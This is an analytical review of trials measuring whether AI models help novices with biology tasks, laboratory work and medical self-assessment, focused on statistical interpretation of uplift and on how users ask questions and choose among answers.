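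Zhang and colleagues' best-known figure about safeguards is that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This figure also needs careful reading, because it counts people who did not mention a difficulty in their written comments, and the published list of prompts for those comments did not ask about refusals. Some participants may have met refusals without thinking them worth mentioning. The figure is good evidence that refusals did not stop most people from working on these questions, but weaker evidence about how much refusals slowed them down.

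### Scores at each checkpoint

Participants recorded their best answer and their confidence every 30 minutes. Participants using the models scored higher over time on most sets of tasks, including the pathogen test and one of the coding tasks, while scores without the models hardly moved. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, says the advantage often grew the longer people worked. A trial with the same people and models that stopped after half an hour would therefore have found less uplift.

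The size of this growth is uncertain because participants could stop if they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. If the later averages include only people who were still working, they cover a different mix of people and questions from the earlier ones.

On the longest task, a virology design problem, the models did not help. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance, and the assisted group's scores fell slightly over time. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so participants mainly had to understand a source they would otherwise have had to find. Zhang and colleagues think this reduced the models' advantage. Their explanation is plausible and would make the task a good example of how uplift depends on the baseline, but no group did the task without the paper, so the study did not test this.

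Comparisons between people and models are especially unreliable on this task. The standalone models did not receive the paper, and two of them refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero for each refusal. The human participants' instructions for the last part accidentally left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria.

### Other studies of people working with AI

Researchers had found the same general pattern before most of these models existed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

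The outcome depended strongly on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. When the people were better, the combination scored 0.46 higher than the people alone. One team had tested both situations with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate in each. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Novices attempting virology questions resemble the people in the hotel experiment, but they start from a much lower score.

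*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering generative AI, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall estimate comes from only 54 experiments and drops to 0.20 without the outliers. It may also be slightly too large, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. Still, the same shortfall has now appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

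People using a model do not always score below the model alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analyzed answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. In a second set of experiments, where people received the AI's advice but could not discuss it, they did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

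Conversation cannot fully explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues' novices could also talk to their models. Prior knowledge is a more likely explanation, because people who can answer only one in twenty questions have very little means of catching an error compared with people who can already answer half.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is related to skill at the task but partly separate from it. At least 38% of the variation in skill at working with AI could not be predicted from skill at the task. People who were better at working out what the AI knew got more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. Two novices with the same lack of biological training could therefore get quite different amounts of misuse uplift from the same model. A description of the threat population that covers only scientific training would miss this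 difference.

People may also learn when to trust a model if they find out which of its answers were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the studies in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 had told participants the correct answers. Results tended to be better with this feedback, especially when the AI also explained itself, but no study had tested the effect of feedback directly. The Scale AI and SecureBio staff who ran the sessions did not have the answers to most of the biology tests, so they could not have given participants this feedback on them. With it, the novices might have come closer to the models' scores.

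### Test scores and real ability

The study measured how well people answer questions and write code, and it is hard to say how much of that performance would carry over to making a weapon. Most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. A determined attacker might work harder and learn to use the models better. On the other hand, multiple-choice questions help a novice a lot, because someone else has already identified the problem and listed the possible answers.

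The tests also leave out physical skill. *From Protocol to Pipette* distinguishes the knowledge and reasoning that this study tested from the ability to carry out the work by hand, where models may help much less. The commentary also points to an intermediate case, in which a novice uses a model to design an experiment that trained staff or an automated laboratory then carry out. That novice would need far less practical skill, and test scores like these would be a better guide to what they could achieve.

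## The Active Site laboratory trial and its reanalysis

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran an eight-week trial in a working laboratory to test whether AI helped novices with the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people, of whom 76 had only the internet and 77 could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

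Four in five participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. For safety, the staff used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected.

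The staff set goals for each task but gave no instructions, and the only laboratory training was in safety. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose supplies from an inventory that included many they did not need. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Everyone took four hours of training in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to groups. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous biological questions. Refusals, which complicated the OpenAI and RAND trials, should therefore have mattered much less here, although a model can still refuse without one.

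Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who scored their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before testing. Most of the scoring used instruments that counted living cells or read a DNA sequence, which left little room for judgment.

### Completion and partial progress

Four people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five without it.

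| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task. The AI group's success rate was nearly 14 percentage points higher, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), even though Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to find a significant improvement than the usual two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average,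 and in fewer attempts. AI probably helped with this task, but Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so the difference could still be due to chance.

Because few people completed most of the tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five in one statistical model, which they decided to do after seeing the results. The model uses the effect of AI on each task to help estimate its effect on the others, and accounts for differences in ability between people. It estimates that the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind is 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This is a reasonable summary, but a single average would hide the difference if AI helped a lot with one laboratory task and not at all with another.

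AI users also got further through the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group reached every step except the final one in assembling DNA. The number of steps makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts as having reached the first four. More AI users started the tasks, and that lead carries through to the later steps. A separate analysis avoids this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. It gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

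### Why the result does not show zero uplift

Too few people completed the core sequence for the trial to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The actual rates were much lower. At the success rate seen without AI, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

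Doubling the odds of finishing would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, which means nearly twice as many novices would finish. The trial would have missed an effect of that size almost two times in three. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

The result still surprised many specialists. In a companion study, biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) had forecast that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They clearly overestimated how many would succeed with AI, but they may have been right about the factor by which AI would raise the success rate. The trial's 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, which rules out the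 15-point gain they expected. The interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so the 2.25-fold increase they expected remains possible.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI evaluation what it measured and which claims the measurement supports. The Active Site trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not raise these novices' completion rate by many percentage points in eight weeks. A claim of zero uplift would require a narrow interval close to no effect, but the trial's interval includes both a more than twofold increase in success and a three-quarters reduction.

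It was still reasonable for people to change their minds about the risk. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the result. He also values the trial for establishing how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. At the success rate in the Active Site trial, a fivefold uplift would mean about one novice in three completing the core sequence. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results, but they saw one another's forecasts at the same time, which could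 have had the same effect by itself.

### Whether some users gained more than others

Hong and colleagues looked for user characteristics that changed the effect of AI and found none. They tested nonverbal reasoning, experience with biology and experience with AI, and used only the cell-growing results because so few people completed the later tasks.

This might seem to count against the claim that uplift depends on the user, but the test could easily have missed large differences. For each trait, Hong and colleagues estimated how the odds ratio for AI changes when the trait rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people vary. For experience of biology, the odds ratio was multiplied by an estimated 0.68, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.36. One standard deviation is about 5 points on the trial's 30-point scale of experience, and the average score was also about 5. The overall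 odds ratio for growing cells was about 1.8. Starting from there, the three values imply roughly these odds ratios:

| Change per standard deviation | No experience (score 0) | Average (score 5) | Some experience (score 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (low end of interval) | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.68 (best estimate) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1.36 (high end of interval) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

At the low end of the range, AI would greatly help complete beginners and hinder people with a little experience, while at the high end, people with a little experience would gain more than beginners. The trial could not distinguish between these possibilities. Comparing effects between groups takes far more participants than measuring one average effect. The estimate for experience with AI was also below 1, at 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16). If anything, people with less experience of either kind gained more, but chance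 could explain both results.

The participants were also too similar for the trial to show how much a trained biologist would gain, which is the question that matters most for misuse. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it compared novices with slightly more experienced novices. Participants also scored about 115 on the reasoning test, on which the general average is 100. Staff gave this test only at the end of the trial, and 127 people took it, so the analysis of reasoning leaves out many who dropped out.

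The choice of scale matters here too, because participants who reasoned better were more likely to succeed at growing cells, with or without AI. If the odds ratio was 1.8 for everyone, AI would have raised the chance of success from about 55% to 69% for a participant whose reasoning was average for the trial. For someone two standard deviations higher, it would have raised the chance from about 82% to 89%, half the gain in percentage points.

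### How participants used the models

The co-author who wrote METR's commentary points out that a trial like this measures both the most a model can do and how well participants can get the model to do it. AI users in the trial sent an average of 23 messages a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write.

Heavier use of the models did not reliably predict success at growing cells. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval, from 0.71 to 2.73, ranges from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use produces better results. The evidence is weak because participants chose how much to use the models. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for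 help, which would make heavy users look less successful even if every answer had helped them.

About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although all three companies' models could examine a photograph of a dish of cells. The share may be lower, because the count leaves out files uploaded to Claude, which the staff could not export. The number of images people uploaded did not predict success (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52), so there is no direct evidence that people failed because they did not send photographs.

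Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. This is plausible because videos can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. But the ranking lists each AI model separately. Some AI users presumably named ChatGPT while others named Claude or Gemini, so YouTube could come first even if AI as a whole helped more people.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced of its value, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users were probably disappointed with the models rather than just worn out by the work. In their conversations, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA and supplies for assembly, which may explain the disappointment.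 AI users requested their first supplies sooner than the others but were no quicker to request the right ones.

### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, examined these mistakes more closely in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They used the AI group's conversations with the models and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what participants had done while assembling DNA. Before doing any physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. Someone with enough information can do this entirely on a computer, so the researchers expected AI to be especially useful for it.

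In the original analysis, this step looked easy. Of the 60 AI users who requested any materials, Hong and colleagues counted 56 as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the laboratory work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong combination. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method, which left 29 people who could have succeeded.

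| What happened to the 77 AI users | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Had the wrong pieces or method | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

As above, the chance of success is q × b, where q is the chance of having a sound plan and b is the chance of carrying it out. The original count implies a q of 73% and a b of 21%, while the reanalysis gives 38% and 41%. Both pairs multiply to the same 16% success rate. But if a future model improves planning and leaves laboratory skill unchanged, each additional sound plan is about twice as likely to succeed under the reanalysis as under the original count.

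Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% may be too high. The 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory, and the others might have failed there with any plan. Counting only the final attempt could add another error, because someone who began with the right pieces, failed in the laboratory and then tried different ones would be listed in the table as having the wrong plan.

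These figures cover only the AI group, so they show where its members failed but not how much AI helped them. Internet users faced the same choice without AI, and 14 of the 76 succeeded, slightly more than in the AI group. The finding that both groups requested the right supplies at similar rates is now less certain, because it depended on the same generous way of counting.

### Replaying old questions on newer models

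Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models avoid several consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that the older models handled badly written questions much worse. Researchers can make such comparisons by giving newer models the questions that the novice participants wrote in 2025 and checking the answers.

Write A(m, w) for the chance that model m gives sound advice in response to a question worded as w. Comparing

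A(new, novice's wording) − A(old, novice's wording)

keeps the user's contribution fixed, so any difference comes from the model. Comparing

A(old, expert's wording) − A(old, novice's wording)

keeps the model fixed and shows how much the novice lost by asking badly.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the older model gives sound advice on 30% of novices' questions and 70% of the same questions rewritten by an expert, while the newer model manages 80% and 90%. Switching to the newer model adds 50 percentage points for the novices. Better wording adds 40 points with the older model but only 10 with the newer one. How much of the failure is due to the user therefore depends on how well the model handles a poor question. If real models have improved in this way, skill at asking questions matters less than it did in 2025, and some of the differences in uplift between users will have shrunk.

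Replaying questions is also much faster than repeating the trial. The original trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR's commentary, and AI companies released four new leading models while it ran. The commentary recommends running perhaps two such trials a year to check quicker tests.

A replay measures the quality of answers, however, and a better answer does not always produce a better result. After a better first answer, a participant would have asked something different next, so the rest of the old conversation is no longer a fair test. A replay also cannot show whether a novice would have believed the better advice, followed it correctly or had the skill to carry it out. It provides no data on people who never asked the relevant question, or on what people could have achieved without AI.

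A rough calculation shows how much the unknowns matter. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a sound plan and 41% of them had carried it out, about 25 of the 77 AI users (32%) would have assembled the DNA. That would be a substantial uplift over the 18% of internet users who did. If those who originally had the wrong plan had been only half as likely to carry out the sound one, the figure would be about 24%. We cannot determine from the replayed answers which figure is closer to the truth, but we could from a new trial.

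### A pilot study at Los Alamos

Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a United States government research center, had already run a much smaller study of the same kind, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology spent three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a common laboratory exercise. Five had only the internet to help them, and the other five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

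Three of the five AI users completed all the steps on their first attempt, compared with one of the five others. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large favoring the AI users about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four AI users and three others had completed the steps. Laboratory tests then found the protein in samples from three AI users and two others. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by helping them write a question for the model. This probably raised success in both groups and made any effect of AI harder to detect.

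The pilot is more useful for what the scientists observed. In early sessions they gave novices a version of ChatGPT that could see, hear and speak, expecting them to prefer it to text. Most found it distracting and went back to reading. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have, an error an experienced technician would have noticed immediately. The o1 model seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were often so long that they slowed people down. These problems arose from a particular combination of model, user and equipment, and a test of the model's biological knowledge would not have found them.

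Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should concentrate on describing how people use AI instead of testing for statistical significance, because participants vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation. They don't think researchers should aim to show that uplift occurs in one population and not in another. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports part of this argument, since the notebooks and conversations showed far more about why people failed than the completion rates did. But description alone cannot show how much people gained. In the Los Alamos study, four out of five novices with AI finished, but so did three of the five people without it. If the scientists had observed only the AI group, they might have given the model most of the credit. And if people vary as much as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, differences between populations are worth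 measuring.

### How much hands-on know-how matters

Many people who doubt that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from experience and find hard to put into words. The Active Site result initially seemed to support them. The models did well on written tests of biology but made little difference to whether participants completed the core sequence, as one would expect if the remaining obstacle was a lack of tacit knowledge.

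Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure reliably and recognize common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that only the expert judgment needed for the hardest of these tasks is a serious barrier, and that the simplest routes to causing harm do not require it. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition.

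Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them presumably had teachers. The Active Site trial is better evidence because nobody taught the participants, and it supports Jia and colleagues on the basic skills. In the internet-only group, which had no AI, 55% of participants managed to grow cells, although specialists had expected this to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

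The trial gives less support to the idea that practical skill is only a minor obstacle. Of the 29 AI users who had a workable plan for assembling DNA, 17 failed. About 94% of all participants did not complete the core sequence, even though staff supplied a working laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. Real attackers would have to obtain the laboratory and materials themselves and join the steps together, which participants did not have to do.

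On the other hand, participants had only 156 hours. By Jia and colleagues' estimates, this is enough time to learn manual techniques alone, but perhaps not to learn to run a long procedure reliably. Some of the people who failed might have succeeded with another few months. The AI group's lead in partial progress would matter more over that longer period if the people who were further along by the eighth week were also the ones who finished. Hong and colleagues suggest that they might be, but the trial ended too soon to show whether they were.

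## The Oxford medical trial: what users ask and what the interface shows

In the laboratory trials, participants could fail because a model gave them bad advice or because they could not carry out good advice by hand. Medical self-assessment removes the second possibility, since people only have to describe symptoms and reach a decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of medical self-assessment that a team led from the University of Oxford ran with 1,298 British adults in 2024. A first version appeared in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the paper in February 2026.

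Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from the common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key. Participants read a scenario, chose a course of action and named every condition they thought relevant. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's.

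Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. The uplift ratio U was therefore roughly 0.7, a case of negative uplift. The statement in the paper's abstract that chatbot users were no better than the control group understates this result.

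The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Chatbot users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is partly due to the scoring. An answer counted as right if it named any one of the conditions in the key, and wrong guesses did not lower the score, so longer lists did better. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a chatbot asked for every relevant condition probably names more. On the course of action, where each scenario had a single right answer, the gap was about 12 points, compared with about 60 for conditions, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

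### Where the right answers were lost

Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for the medical conditions the models mentioned, to find the stage at which correct answers dropped out.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model during a conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the user at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

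The first loss came from what users told the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out some of the facts needed. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations, treats leading questions as a risk because they can make a model agree with the user.

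The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Two users described a brain bleed in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss came after a model had given a correct answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and users had to choose among them. Users got 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

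Unlike the Scale AI and SecureBio scores, these figures can separate the effect of asking badly from the effect of failing to keep right answers. As before, a is the chance that the model gives the user a right answer, which averaged 68.6% here, and k is the chance that the user keeps it. At most 34.5% of users succeeded, so k cannot have been much above 50%, even if no user ever found a relevant condition without the model's help. If users had told the models everything and still kept only half of the right answers, about 48% would have succeeded, which is roughly the most the control group can have scored. If they had asked just as badly but kept every right answer, 69% would have succeeded. Choosing among the answers was therefore the bigger problem. The two problems are connected, though, because a model that knows all the symptoms can probably state the right answer more firmly, and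 more users might then accept it.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical chatbots with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked out 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. Exam questions skip both of the steps at which the participants went wrong, because somebody who knows the answer has already selected the relevant facts and written out the options.

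An exam format can also make a model look worse than it is. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, presented newer models with an asthma emergency and varied only the answer format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 trials when it could write freely, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter from A to D. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. No patients took part, so the experiment does not conflict with the Oxford trial, but it shows that a test score can understate a model's performance in ordinary use as well as overstate it.

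Simulated users behaved differently from real ones, even though they also held conversations. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient, under instructions to have no medical knowledge and to keep its messages short. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. How often simulated patients named a relevant condition in a scenario did not help predict how often real people would.

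This is probably because a model told to act ignorant can still identify which symptoms matter, and ten copies of it don't differ in which details they pick out or whose advice they rely on. The simulated patients still did much worse than the models given the full text, so some of the loss may come from conveying a case in a series of short messages, whether a person or a model writes them.

Simulated users have differed from real ones in other studies too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that AI agents doing customer-service tasks succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated ones, which volunteered all the relevant information and never lost patience. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing,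 and found a large gap in behavior. This evidence suggests that simulated novices, though cheaper and safer to use in misuse trials than real people, would overstate what a typical novice gets from a model and hide most of the variation between novices.

### Skill at working with AI

If people lose right answers by asking and choosing badly, some should lose fewer than others. Riedl and Weidmann tried to measure skill at working with AI as a trait separate from the ability to solve the same problems alone. They used existing data in which people answered three multiple-choice questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The original researchers had assigned the model at random, and participants earned ten cents for each right answer.

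Riedl and Weidmann's statistical model gives each person two abilities. For person i and question j,

log-odds of a right answer alone = θ(i) − β(j)

log-odds of a right answer with AI = κ(i) − (β(j) + γ(j)).

Here θ is the person's ability alone, κ is the same person's ability with AI, β is how hard the question is for people alone, and γ is the change in difficulty when they have AI. Two people who both have a θ of 0 would score the same on a test of their own knowledge, getting half of the questions right at a difficulty of 0. But if their κ values are 0.5 and 1.5, and γ is 0, they will get 62% and 82% of those questions right with AI.

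The two abilities can be estimated separately because the same 396 questions appeared in both phases. About five people answered each question alone and fifteen answered it with AI, so the statistical model can separate the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the person answering them. A model with two abilities predicted unseen answers clearly better than a model with one. The correlation between the two abilities is less certain. The main estimate is 0.34, but it is 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone, which gives a better measure of θ. The earlier figure of at least 38% of variation that task skill cannot predict comes from the top of the range around this second estimate.

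People improved by about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. The two models scored 32 points apart on their own, but roughly six apart when people used them. Comparing the models by their own scores would have greatly exaggerated the difference in uplift.

Less able people gained more, as many workplace studies have also found. Riedl and Weidmann write that AI narrowed the gap between the best and worst users by 59%, but this is the fall in variance, which is a squared quantity. The standard deviation is closer to what most people mean by a gap, and it fell by about 35%. Part of that fall is a ceiling effect, because people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

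People's ability without AI mattered about half as much once they had AI. The part of κ unrelated to θ mattered more on questions the AI tended to get right, which suggests that better models could make skill at working with AI more valuable. The replayed laboratory questions suggested the opposite, because newer models handled badly written questions better. Both could be true if newer models handle poor wording better but users still have to decide what to ask for and what to believe. Two models are too few to tell.

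Riedl and Weidmann propose that theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows and intends, makes someone good at this. They had language models rate each person's messages for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew and adapting the message to it. The earlier finding that people who do this get more from AI rests on these ratings. The AI also gave better answers on questions where a person did this more than usual. Somebody who does this well would be less likely to leave out a symptom, which was the most common fault in the Oxford conversations.

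The effect is plausible but modest. The ratings account for only about 5% of the variation in the part of κ unrelated to θ, and human raters agreed poorly about who showed the skill. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a clear message can produce a better answer whether or not its writer was thinking about the AI's point of view. They make no claims about individuals because three questions are far too few to rank anyone, which also means nobody could yet use the trait to sort a threat population.

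GPT-4o helped people a lot in these experiments but hurt them in the Oxford trial. The tasks differed in ways that affect what users ask and which answer they choose. A multiple-choice question contains every fact the model needs, and its options rule out most wrong answers. The Oxford scenarios mixed the important symptoms with details about diet, habits and medical history, and left users to decide what to mention.

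### Whether people can learn it

Trials with doctors suggest that training might help, but none isolates its effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an American trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors scored a median of 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting as one explanation but did not test it. In a later trial in Pakistan, 58 doctors first took 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who then had GPT-4o averaged 71%, compared with 43% for those with ordinary online resources, according to LUMS, a university whose researchers took part.

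The training does not necessarily explain the difference between 2 points and 28. Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had the training, including those without GPT-4o, so the trial cannot show how much the model would have helped untrained doctors. The doctors without AI also scored far lower than their American counterparts, which left more room for improvement. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* (2026) compared doctors before and after a course and found higher scores when they used AI afterwards. Its participants were volunteers and it had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the course from that of the AI.

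The best evidence that people learn by themselves comes from image generation. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) found that people using OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced better images than people using its predecessor, DALL-E 2. Running the old prompts on the new model produced only about half of the improvement. The rest came from people changing their prompts to suit the better model. If the same is true in biology, replaying the 2025 laboratory questions on newer models would miss a good part of what novices could now achieve.

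This kind of learning takes time, so a short trial can miss it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people stop asking for things a model does badly. When a better model arrives, they may not try those tasks again for a while, and an experiment during that period would find little or no improvement.

### What the interface changes

A chatbot can ask some of the questions itself. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this through Google's Fitbit app with 13,917 people who had real symptoms. It randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of an assistant, which differed in their instructions. In one version, users led the conversation, as they do with most chatbots. In the other four, the assistant interviewed them, using either standard medical questions or its own, before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

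All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate than the user-led one. The correct diagnosis was among the assistant's top five suggestions 77.5% of the time when it asked standard questions and 72.1% when it asked its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues report an average gain of 27.57% over the user-led version, which therefore scored roughly 47% if they mean percentage points or 59% if they mean a relative gain. The gain is large either way, and it came without a more knowledgeable model.

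The experiment addresses only the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial. Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list of five diagnoses, not what users concluded from it, and users can easily choose the wrong one. The diagnoses they checked the list against also came from participants' own reports, and fewer than one in ten participants supplied one.

A model's questions help only if the user can answer them. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), researchers instructed two models to help users work out what they wanted. One mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer, and its results got worse. The other offered concrete options to react to, and its results improved. Simulated users are weak evidence, as the Oxford trial showed, but the point probably holds for novices. Most people can say when a headache began, but a beginner with a failed experiment may not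 know which detail the model is asking about.

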